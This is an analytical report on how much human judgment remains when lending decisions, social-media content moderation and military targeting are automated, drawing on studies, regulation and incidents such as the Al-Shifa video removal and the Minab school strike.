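In the years before the 2008 financial crisis, lenders sold many risky mortgages to investors, who saw the hard information but never met the borrowers. Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig argued in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010) that this discouraged lenders from gathering soft information. They compared loans on either side of a FICO score of 620, above which lenders could sell a loan more easily. Among loans with little documentation, where an officer's enquiries matter most, those just above the line defaulted about 10% to 25% more often than those just below it, even though their borrowers should have been very slightly safer.

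Bubb and Kaufman replied in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014) that lenders had adopted the threshold because Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae told them to look harder at borrowers below 620. In some groups of loans, defaults jumped at 620 although the share of loans lenders sold did not. Stamper's letter supports this reply. On either account, the loans just below 620 did better because people had examined them more carefully. This is some of the best evidence that human underwriting can catch bad loans, and it conflicts with the coin-flipping result from Freddie Mac's contest. One possible reason for the conflict is that an underwriter deciding whether to lend can still ask the borrower questions.

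In *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (2015), Rajan, Seru and Vig fitted a default model to loans from years when lenders sold few of their loans. The model underestimated defaults in later years, when lenders sold many. Its errors were largest for borrowers about whom soft information was most valuable.

Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants with a certain score would default, and loan officers spot and refuse 5 of those 10. The records then show 5 defaults among 95 loans, so a model trained on them gives this score a default risk of 5.3%. If the lender then dismisses the officers because the score predicts so well, the default rate at that score rises to 10%. The score seemed reliable partly because the officers had been removing the worst cases from the data. Any organisation that trains a system on cases that people have screened, and then stops the screening, runs the same risk.

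Economists disagree about how much any of this contributed to the crash. Foote and colleagues found that average mortgages grew at similar rates for rich and poor borrowers during the boom of the 2000s, and they blame a widespread belief that house prices would keep rising. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan reply that the new underwriting rules also increased borrowing at every income level. They estimate that the gradual spread of the programs could account for a 16% rise in national house prices between 1993 and 2005, though this is a rough figure extrapolated from a few early users to the whole country. They also found that prices in different places moved together more when lenders there relied on the same programs, which repeat the same mistakes everywhere, unlike thousands of individual underwriters.

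### Can people improve on a model?

Randomised experiments avoid many of these arguments. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) studied 140,000 applications to a large American car lender, randomly assigned to human underwriters or an algorithm. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and defaulted 6.8% less often, so if 10% of the underwriters' loans had defaulted, about 9.3% of the algorithm's would have.

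People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did much worse on risky and complicated ones, especially where their own interests could conflict with the lender's. This counts against the common plan of letting a machine handle routine cases and leaving the difficult ones to people.

For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to lenders, and gave a random half of the lenders a slider to adjust the score. Sutherland (2021), in *Technology is changing lending*, reports that the lenders who moved away from the model's recommended credit line later had larger falls in late payment and received bigger orders from their customers.

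The two results are compatible because Jansen and colleagues measured what happens when people replace a model, while Costello and colleagues measured what people add to one. A lender who knows that a customer has just lost its biggest contract can improve a score that leaves this out, even if the lender, working alone, would do worse than the score. The lenders with sliders could also leave the model's output unchanged when they had nothing to add.

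The World Economic Forum's *Should credit checks be automated?* (2014) describes a study in which the average loan officer at one lender added yearly profit worth three times their pay, compared with an algorithm that used only hard information. Some officers lost money. The algorithm was simulated, and a better one would have narrowed the gap.

### Which loans people still underwrite

People still decide mainly the loans that a program cannot settle. A lender may have to underwrite a mortgage by hand because the program rated it "caution" or because the applicant has too little credit history to score. *Automated Underwriting* (2006), a post on the blog Credit Slips, noted that the programs ignored rent and utility payments, which are often the only regular payments that applicants with little credit history can show. A loan officer can ask for receipts for those payments, and may also notice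 errors in a credit report that a program would treat as correct.

Cost explains some of this division. Passmore and Sparks argued in *The Effect of Automated Underwriting on the Profitability of Mortgage Securitization* (1997) that automation made low-risk applicants much cheaper to process but might save little on high-risk ones. People still decide on loans to large companies because, as the Federal Reserve Board wrote in 2007, such loans are too few, too large and too unlike one another for a standard model. A thorough review also adds little to the cost of a $50 million loan.

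A rule can also require people to review some loan applications. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insures mortgages for borrowers with small deposits, used to require manual underwriting for applicants who had both a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income. It dropped the requirement in 2016. *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* (Gao, Yi and Zhang, 2024) studied the FHA's move to algorithms, and other researchers cite it as showing that the move did not make borrowers more likely to default. In 2019 the FHA nevertheless sent some of its riskiest applications back to human underwriters.

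Human underwriters may be most useful when conditions change. Khoei (2026) suggests that many car lenders still rely on them because they protect a lender when events make its model's training data a poor guide. To test this, Khoei compared loans just above and just below the credit scores at which lenders switched to automated underwriting. The automated loans did better in stable times, but the human-underwritten loans did better after Covid-19 arrived. A lender that keeps underwriters for such times has to pay them in the years when the model does better, and if Bainbridge's argument applies here, it must also give them enough ordinary loans to keep up their skills.

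### Machine learning and language models

Newer models can find more complicated patterns than a scorecard can. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Ramadorai and Walther found that machine learning predicted mortgage default more accurately than older methods, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to benefit from the switch to machine learning.

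Language models bring back racial bias that scorecards had reduced. Bowen, Price, Stein and Yang (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, gave commercial language models loan applications that differed only in the applicant's race. The models recommended refusing Black applicants more often than white applicants, and a Black applicant needed a credit score about 120 points higher to have the same chance of approval. Instructing the models to avoid bias removed most of the difference. Those models are now old, and the researchers had told them each applicant's race, which a lender's scoring system is not allowed to use. But a lender can find a language model's biases only by testing it, while every weight in a scorecard can be read before the scorecard is used.

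Some lenders are looking for better ways to combine people with these systems. In a field experiment by Tian Lu of Arizona State University, loan officers made fairer and more accurate decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

A company in China's Zhejiang province lends small businesses several hundred thousand yuan at a time. Presentation slides for *The value of Man in AI and Man* show that its loan officers made lending decisions alone from 2016 to 2020, and an AI made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then brought the officers back to make the final decisions, with the AI's recommendations available to them.

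Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, found that the officers added more to the profit from the AI's recommendations when they used more soft information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the company's. The officers' written comments covered topics such as a firm's prospects, its owner's family support and the reasons for a lawsuit. A loan of that size can earn enough to cover an hour of an officer's time. The company had seen two and a half years of results without officers when it chose to pay for them again.

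## Why are online platforms replacing human moderators?

A social media post earns its platform far less than a business loan earns a lender, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, applies its rules to billions of posts. Paid moderators have therefore only ever reviewed a small share of posts, and software has mostly chosen which ones. The largest platforms are now letting software decide many of the cases it used to pass to people. Newer systems, built on language models, cost much less than moderators, and the platforms say these systems also make fewer mistakes.

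### How a post reaches a person

A *classifier*, a program that has learned from thousands of human decisions, estimates how likely a post is to break a particular rule, such as a ban on hate speech. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), a separate program then decides whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that the software may remove a post rated nearly certain to break a rule, and that it puts less certain cases in a queue for reviewers. Posts that are spreading fast, could do serious harm or probably break a rule go to the front. Meta says that software settles some user reports by itself, so a person may not read a post that has been reported.

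In the second week of November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video of dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza. The caption condemned the attack. Meta's rules banned videos that showed internal organs outside a medical setting, and its software removed the post without human review. When the user appealed, the software rejected the appeal, also without human review, because the classifier had "a high confidence level" that the video broke the rules.

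The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to rule on selected disputes. After the Board took the case, Meta reviewed the video again and could not tell whether it showed organs. Meta concluded that the post should have stayed up even if organs were visible, because the user had shared it to raise awareness. It restored the video behind a warning screen. The full history is in the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital*.

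The appeal was useless as a check because it relied on the same kind of score that had caused the removal. A classifier that misclassifies a news video as gore will probably do so again. When violent posts surged after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October, Meta had also made such errors more likely by lowering the score at which software removed graphic content from Israel and Gaza.

### What one threshold changes

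Suppose that a platform's classifier gives 400,000 posts a day a score of 50% or more, and that the scores are accurate on average.

| Score | Posts a day | Break the rules | Don't break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 200,000 | 196,000 | 4,000 |
| 80% to 95% | 100,000 | 88,000 | 12,000 |
| 50% to 80% | 100,000 | 65,000 | 35,000 |

If the threshold for automatic removal is 95%, the software removes 200,000 posts a day and people review another 200,000. At two minutes per post and six working hours a day, that takes about 1,111 reviewers. Lowering the threshold to 80% halves the number of reviewers, but nobody reviews the posts in the middle row anymore, and the software removes 12,000 innocent ones a day. If reviewers would have kept three-quarters of those, the lower threshold wrongly removes an extra 9,000 posts a day.

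If the platform loses all its reviewers, it can remove everything that scores above 50%, including 51,000 innocent posts. Or it can leave up everything that scores below 95%, including 153,000 posts that break the rules. Without a reviewer, removing a post does less expected harm than leaving it up when

*p* > *R* / (*R* + *V*)

where *p* is the chance that the post breaks the rules, *R* the harm of removing an innocent post and *V* the harm of leaving up a bad one. If a company considers the two errors equally harmful, it should remove posts that score above 50%. If it considers leaving up a bad post three times as harmful, the threshold falls to 25%. Lowering the threshold after 7 October amounted to giving *V* more weight. This is relocated judgment, and the cost *R* is largely an externality, because the user loses the post and the public loses whatever it would have learned from it.

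### What happened when YouTube sent its reviewers home

When Covid-19 closed its moderation offices in March 2020, YouTube could either remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check or let software remove more videos without review. It chose to rely more on software, and it deliberately accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, as it explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). The table combines 2020 counts from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020) with later counts from Google (2022).

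| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 | July–September 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million | 5.6 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 | 271,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 | 29,000 |
| Reinstated, as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% | 11% |

In the second quarter of 2020, YouTube's removals nearly doubled and its reinstatements almost quadrupled, so at least 161,000 removals were wrong. If the appealed videos had been typical, half of all removals, or 5.7 million, would have been wrong. The true number was probably far lower, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But uploaders also had less reason than usual to appeal, because YouTube mostly stopped issuing penalty strikes for videos that no person had reviewed.

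The comparison does not isolate the effect of losing the reviewers, because YouTube changed its thresholds at the same time. Facebook also lost many of its moderators, but apparently preferred removing too little to removing too much. Its removals of suicide-related content fell by 79%, and those of child sexual abuse material by almost half, according to figures from the news site Protocol, reported by Tubefilter. Reviewers had both cleared innocent posts and confirmed bad ones, and YouTube gave up the first check while Facebook gave up the second.

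By September 2020 YouTube was bringing reviewers back. Neal Mohan, its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that machines could not be as precise as people. He said YouTube needed trained reviewers for more nuanced decisions, such as those about harassment, hate speech and medical misinformation (Tubefilter, 2020). In a normal quarter, YouTube's reviewers cleared millions of videos that its software had flagged.

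The 2022 figures suggest the decisions had improved by then, although people may also have been filing weaker appeals. People appealed against 4.8% of removals in 2022, compared with 2.9% in the spring of 2020.

### The cuts at TikTok and Meta

In October 2024 TikTok cut fewer than 500 jobs in Malaysia, mostly in moderation, Reuters reported. The company said that software already removed 80% of the content that broke its rules. In 2025 it moved to close a moderation team of about 150 in Berlin, and that August it put several hundred jobs in London at risk. By then it said that automation accounted for more than 85% of removals. TikTok was also moving some of the work to contractors and other offices, so software did not take over all of it. The percentage also includes posts that software removed by mistake and omits those it wrongly left up.

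On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) said it would introduce more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors. These include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Meta gave accuracy, speed and language coverage as its reasons. In early tests, one system caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Another stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught. The new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the old ones covered about 80 languages.

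Meta also promised to move to "AI-first enforcement" only where a system had consistently beaten existing methods in all its tests. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will still write the policies, train and check the models, and make the most complex decisions. It lists reports to the police and final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts as examples, but not appeals against the removal of a single post.

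The change went quickly. In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that language models had already replaced about half of Meta's human review requests. By the end of the year, Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content, as heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relates. (Meta had begun to automate most of its risk reviews of new product features a year earlier.)

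Insiders told the Financial Times that Meta was instead hurrying mainly to help pay for its enormous investments in AI. Meta denied this. Four people estimated that the change could save billions of dollars a year, according to a Chinese summary of the report, *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026). Meta could want both the savings and greater accuracy. The cost motive matters most where the new system is worse than human moderators, because a company that needs the money may use it there anyway.

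Meta competes with other companies to build AI, and every dollar it saves on moderators can go towards that. Even if a law made all social networks keep their moderators, Meta would still want the money to build AI. This pressure differs from the one on lenders and stock traders, because users do not pay for moderation and a platform cannot win them by charging less for it.

### Are the new systems better?

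In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that moderation was running on "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). They said that the AI systems missed nuance, especially outside English, and wrongly removed posts. One employee said that it had become "so much more difficult" to reach somebody who could fix a complicated case (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that its latest tests showed the systems making 13% fewer mistakes than people on average while finding 10% more violations.

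The new systems could make fewer mistakes than people overall but far more in less widely used languages. Suppose that 95% of decisions concern posts in widely used languages, and that people make mistakes equally often in every language. If the systems made 20% fewer mistakes than people in the widely used languages and 2.2 times as many in the rest, they would still make 13% fewer overall. Meta would have to publish results by language to rule this out. It had also given the Financial Times the same two figures in June, so they don't measure how the expansion since then has affected moderation.

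Some languages have no human moderator to replace, and a platform that has never employed anyone who reads a language can only improve by adding a system that understands some of it. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) lists better moderation in such languages, clearer explanations to users and fewer wrongful removals among the possible benefits. The Board also warns that language models have trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and asks whether they can be trusted in a crisis. It has had confidential access to Meta's system and is preparing guidance for the whole industry, which may help outsiders judge Meta's system better than the company's averages do.

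Outside groups' counts of moderation errors are weak evidence so far. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the number of cases the group hears about depends partly on how many people know of it, and some takedowns may be correct or the mistakes of human moderators.

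The best argument for automation may be the harm that moderation does to moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Two contractors, Cognizant and later Sama, left the business, and Platformer's *The content moderation problem that isn't going away* concluded that nobody had a good answer to the workers' suffering. Meta says technology is better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content. Reviewers who watch graphic videos for hours may also exercise poor judgment.

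The same class of content includes evidence of war crimes. The same footage of a wounded child can be posted to glorify an attack or to document it. Judging the Al-Shifa post required someone to read its caption and know why people share such videos. The Board found that Meta's software did not appear able to apply a warning screen to a graphic video posted to condemn violence. It was also unclear whether the classifiers could send such a video to a human reviewer.

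Once people have judged a video, matching software can recognise copies and treat them the same way, so nobody has to watch it thousands of times. Meta did this with the Al-Shifa video after restoring it, and identical copies now stay up behind a warning screen. However, the software also repeats a reviewer's mistakes across copies, and it handles small changes poorly. Meta gives the example of a false headline that becomes true when somebody changes two words.

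The language models also depend on the people they replace. Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, heise reports. This is the codifier's curse that Catalini and colleagues described. The models will need correcting as slang and politics change, but if fewer people decide cases, Meta will have fewer new human decisions to correct them with.

### What the European rules require

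The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets platforms remove posts automatically but restricts how they handle complaints. If a user contests a removal, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means". It applies to all but small platforms, and also covers complaints that a platform wrongly left something up. An automatic rejection like the one in the Al-Shifa case would probably have broken this rule if the user had been in the EU. (Broader rights to human review are the subject of "Do laws that require a human decision work?".)

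In the spring of 2020, YouTube reversed half of the removals that people appealed, but people appealed fewer than 3% of removals. A rule requiring a human decision on every appeal would still have left more than 11 million removals in place, including those of people who did not know they could appeal or did not think it worth the trouble.

The article also leaves room for review in name only, because "supervision" could mean a person who reads each complaint or one who monitors a system that handles thousands. A supervisor who sees only the post and its score may well repeat the software's mistake. In October 2025 the European Commission said in preliminary findings that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not seem to let users give explanations or evidence.

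The DSA also makes the largest platforms publish how many moderators they have for each official EU language, along with the moderators' qualifications and the error rates of automated systems. In the first reports, in late 2023, X (formerly Twitter) reported 2,294 moderators for the EU and YouTube reported 16,974. X had one who worked in Dutch. Regulators and journalists can use these figures to do a rough version of the staffing calculation from the beginning of this report. But the law sets no minimum number of moderators, so a platform can dismiss half of them and still comply if it publishes the new figure. TikTok announced its cuts in Berlin while these rules were in force.

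### The Oversight Board and the unions

The Oversight Board can overrule Meta on the cases it takes, and the prospect of a ruling can lead Meta to reverse its own decision. Meta restored the Al-Shifa video with a warning screen after the Board selected the case but before it ruled. The Board then approved the warning screen but objected that Meta had also stopped recommending the video to adults. It blamed "insufficient human oversight" of automated moderation for the original removal.

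But the Board works slowly and on a tiny scale. Its ruling on Al-Shifa was one of its first two expedited decisions, which took 12 days instead of the usual 90, PBS reported. That is still slow for news from a war. The ruling also affected the post more than the moderation system. Meta had called the lower thresholds temporary, but it had not restored the old ones by 11 December, a month after the removal. In October 2026 the Board again criticised Meta, this time over errors affecting political accounts in the United States and Brazil. It called for more consistent and transparent enforcement around elections, according to IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026).

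Unions have tried to influence the cuts. TikTok's moderators in Berlin went on strike in July 2025 with the support of the union ver.di. In London, TikTok announced its planned cuts a week before staff were due to vote on union recognition, and unions accused it of trying to prevent the vote. TikTok said it was reorganising its moderation work. Under German law, a works council, which represents a company's employees, can delay job cuts and bargain over compensation, but it cannot forbid the cuts. Ver.di asked for severance pay worth three years' salary and a notice period a year longer than usual. If TikTok had agreed to both demands, replacing the moderators would have become more expensive, but TikTok would not have had to keep them reviewing videos after the notice period ended.

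## How much human judgment remains in military targeting?

An army cannot undo a missile strike the way a platform can restore a post it removed by mistake. Armies still have reasons to rush or skip human review of targets. Their enemies may decide faster, and technology companies compete to sell them faster systems.

### Rivalry between states

Soldiers often describe a battle as a race between decision cycles. Each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts, a sequence that the American air force colonel John Boyd called the OODA loop. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) explains that AI gives an army an advantage if it helps the army complete this loop before the enemy does. If a mobile missile launcher stops for 20 minutes to fire and then drives away, a staff that takes half an hour to approve a strike will miss it, however carefully it reviewed the target. The American defence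 secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senators that "we absolutely have to stay ahead", according to Lee's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

The race to automate targeting resembles the one in stock trading, where a slow firm loses the trade. But a trading firm sees every day how much money it loses by being slow, while an army finds out only in a war whether it is too slow. In peacetime it has to guess how fast its rivals have become, and it will probably overestimate them, since it would rather waste money than lose. States also find it harder than firms to agree on restraint. An inspector can count missiles, but a software update could let a weapon fire without human approval, and no outsider would notice. Most of the harm from a wrong strike falls on foreign civilians, who, unlike a firm's customers, cannot respond by going elsewhere.

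Armies also face a pressure to automate that lenders and share traders do not, because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Once the link fails, a drone that needs a person's approval cannot attack. A former Pentagon official cited this problem when arguing in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons.

### From detection to strike

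The Maven Smart System is the American military's main targeting software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes what it can do in the process from spotting a target to hitting it. The table lists these capabilities alongside the decisions that people normally make.

| Stage | What the software can do | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Combine radar signals, images and intercepted messages on one map | Whether an object is what it appears to be |
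| Select | List targets by type and rank them by importance | Whether each one is a lawful military target, and which civilians are nearby |
| Match | Suggest a unit, a weapon and a route | Which plan to use |
| Approve | Send the order to the unit | Whether to strike |
| Strike | Guide the missile, using the weapon's own software | Whether to call off the attack, if there is still time |
| Assess | Read damage reports and produce a new list of targets | Whether to strike again |

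Commanders have usually made other decisions before any of this begins, such as which kinds of target matter most and how much harm to civilians they will accept.

When officials say that a human makes the decision, they generally mean the fourth stage. But the officer who approves a strike depends on answers from the earlier stages. If an analyst has wrongly accepted that a school is a barracks, the officer approves the strike believing that the target is a barracks. With Maven, a commander can choose a target and how to attack it by clicking on a screen, so approval may take very little time.

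### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Maven is a *decision-support system*. It recommends targets and plans, and people decide whether to act on them. An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets by itself once somebody has activated it. David Deptula, a retired air force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction was between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". (The kill chain is the sequence in the table.)

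*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) relates the Pentagon's three levels of weapon autonomy to the human's role. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, so the person is "in the loop." With an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, the person is "on the loop" and can stop an attack. A fully autonomous weapon needs neither human approval nor human supervision.

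Some weapons have long been able to choose their own targets. In the 1980s the United States deployed two air defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, that could attack incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once their operators had switched on that mode (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). A missile that flies at one kilometre a second and appears on radar 30 kilometres away arrives in half a minute. If ten arrive together, a crew that approves each interception has three seconds for each. The crew therefore uses its judgment beforehand, when it decides whether to switch on the automatic mode.

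Few people object to a machine that shoots down missiles, since nobody is inside them, but such a machine can also shoot down aircraft. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software.

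### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's Lavender is a decision-support system, but human approval was close to nominal, according to six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers cited by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine in April 2024. Abraham reported that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. The army had checked a few hundred of Lavender's selections by hand and found about 90% were right, and it then let officers act on the rest without examining the underlying evidence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. The main check was that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks.

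At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If 10% were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who did not belong to an armed group. Checking each target's sex would remove the women among them, but not the policemen or the men who shared a militant's name. The figures do not show how many of the people on the list the army attacked.

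The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database that helped analysts cross-check intelligence, and said analysts had to verify independently that each target met legal requirements. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did under pressure. Records of how long each officer spent on a case and which files they opened would help settle the matter, but the military has not published any.

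A second Israeli system, Gospel, recommends buildings rather than people as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel produced 100 a day during the war of May 2021, a rate 730 times as high. The military said that analysts examined Gospel's recommendations too, but they would have much less time for each one unless the number of analysts grew as well.

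### Maven and the war in Iran

The American figures show a similar change. With Maven, 20 people in the army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report. The corps's first trial, in August 2020, had not gone especially well. By March 2026 every regional command was using the system, and the Pentagon planned to give it stable long-term funding, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

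Maven's largest known use was in Operation Epic Fury, the American air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The United States reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have processed without Maven, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

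Suppose 20 people were on duty around the clock and had to handle 1,000 targets in a day. They would have 480 working hours in total, or about 29 minutes per target for everything from reading the intelligence to choosing the weapon. With 2,000 people on duty, there would be 48 working hours per target. This example illustrates how much of the saving in staff could come from spending less time on checking. It is not an estimate of what happened, because the real campaign involved far more than one team and armies prepare many targets before a war.

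In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. At the 60% rate, the software would get 400 out of 1,000 tanks wrong. If an analyst looked at those 400 images afresh and was right 84% of the time, 64 errors would remain, whereas an analyst who accepted the software's answers would leave all 400. The estimate of 64 is optimistic, because an image the software gets wrong is often hard for a person too. Maven has changed a great deal since those tests, and they do not show how often it mistook a harmless vehicle for a tank, which is the mistake more likely to kill civilians.

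### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts range from 150 to 175, and at least 123 of the dead were children.

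The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military base. Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch there. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relayed these details from American press reports of September 2026 about an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. The investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI. Some staff at Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the campaign, had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

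The investigators also blamed staffing cuts, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The article, from a newsletter hostile to the Trump administration, summarises Bloomberg's report on the inquiry. Its headline mentions only AI, but the findings it describes include several causes.

AI's role in the Iran school strike is still disputed. In March, officials told the New York Times that the error was probably human and unlikely to have resulted from new technology. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Just Security cites reporting that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. The Pentagon opened an independent investigation in March (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), and in July members of Congress demanded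 the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had still not published them in late October.

That month David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but an officer with final authority cannot judge a target properly if the file wrongly describes a school as a military site. It matters more which account of the failure is correct. If the only problem was a database that nobody had updated, the remedy is better records. If staff relied on Maven to find errors it could not find, they needed training and more time. If commanders ignored a warning, the human in the loop failed.

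People made such mistakes before they had this software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and that American aircraft hit a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Minab is a useful test of the argument for speed because the target could not move. The school had stood there for years, and an analyst with an hour to spare could have looked at a recent picture of it. Commanders may have had good reasons to hit many targets on the first day, before Iranian forces could scatter, but those reasons were much weaker for an old building than for a missile launcher.

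### Can human approval keep pace?

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote on 11 March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours and sometimes days. Hegseth has also said that humans make the decisions. The law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but, as CNN points out, does not explicitly limit where in the kill chain they may use AI. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) also argues that human judgment remained central to targeting in Iran, although AI changed how people exercised it.

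Critics reply that humans may make the final decision in name only. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval might not be enough as AI reduced the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a research institute in London, told the newspaper The National that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias.

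Faster targeting does not have to reduce scrutiny. Suppose a team spends nine hours finding each target and one hour checking it, and software then finds targets almost instantly. The team could now spend ten hours checking each target, or check ten times as many for an hour each. But this assumes that the staff does not shrink, and the XVIII Airborne Corps cut its targeting staff by 99%. Although Cooper has said who decides, the public does not know how long the checks took or how often anyone rejected a target.

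The Pentagon may also be moving people from approving strikes to supervising them. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a blog post by the software company SoftwareSeni, describes a targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 and Bloomberg reported on in June. By the post's account, commanders would supervise strikes that AI initiates and could veto them, sometimes within seconds. That would be hard to reconcile with Cooper's promise. But the Pentagon has not released the text, and a secondhand summary is weak evidence of what it requires.

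### A directive about weapons

The main American rule is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has never had a clear definition, as Liang (2026) writes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Cove, an Australian army website, cites the phrase alongside Britain's "appropriate human oversight", which is no more precise.

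Lawfare explains that the directive bans no autonomous weapons, though many people think it does, and only determines which ones need an extra review by senior officials. A former official whose office drafted the 2023 version wrote in War on the Rocks that it doesn't require a human in the loop either. Yet in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official cited the directive as maintaining that a human operator "has always been in the loop".

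The senior review has also been a weak check. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or officials had granted waivers. The deputy secretary can waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need, when the pressure to compete with another state is strongest.

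The directive is also limited to weapons, whereas Maven advises people who then order a strike. The directive's best-known phrase therefore does little to preserve the role of the analysts and officers who check Maven's targets. A cruise missile that flies to a building chosen by an officer is not an autonomous weapon, even if software put the building on the officer's list.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished. Five days after the order, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the phrase about human judgment into law. The bill would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, require the system to record how it selected targets, and bar AI from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. It was uncertain whether Congress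 would pass the bill.

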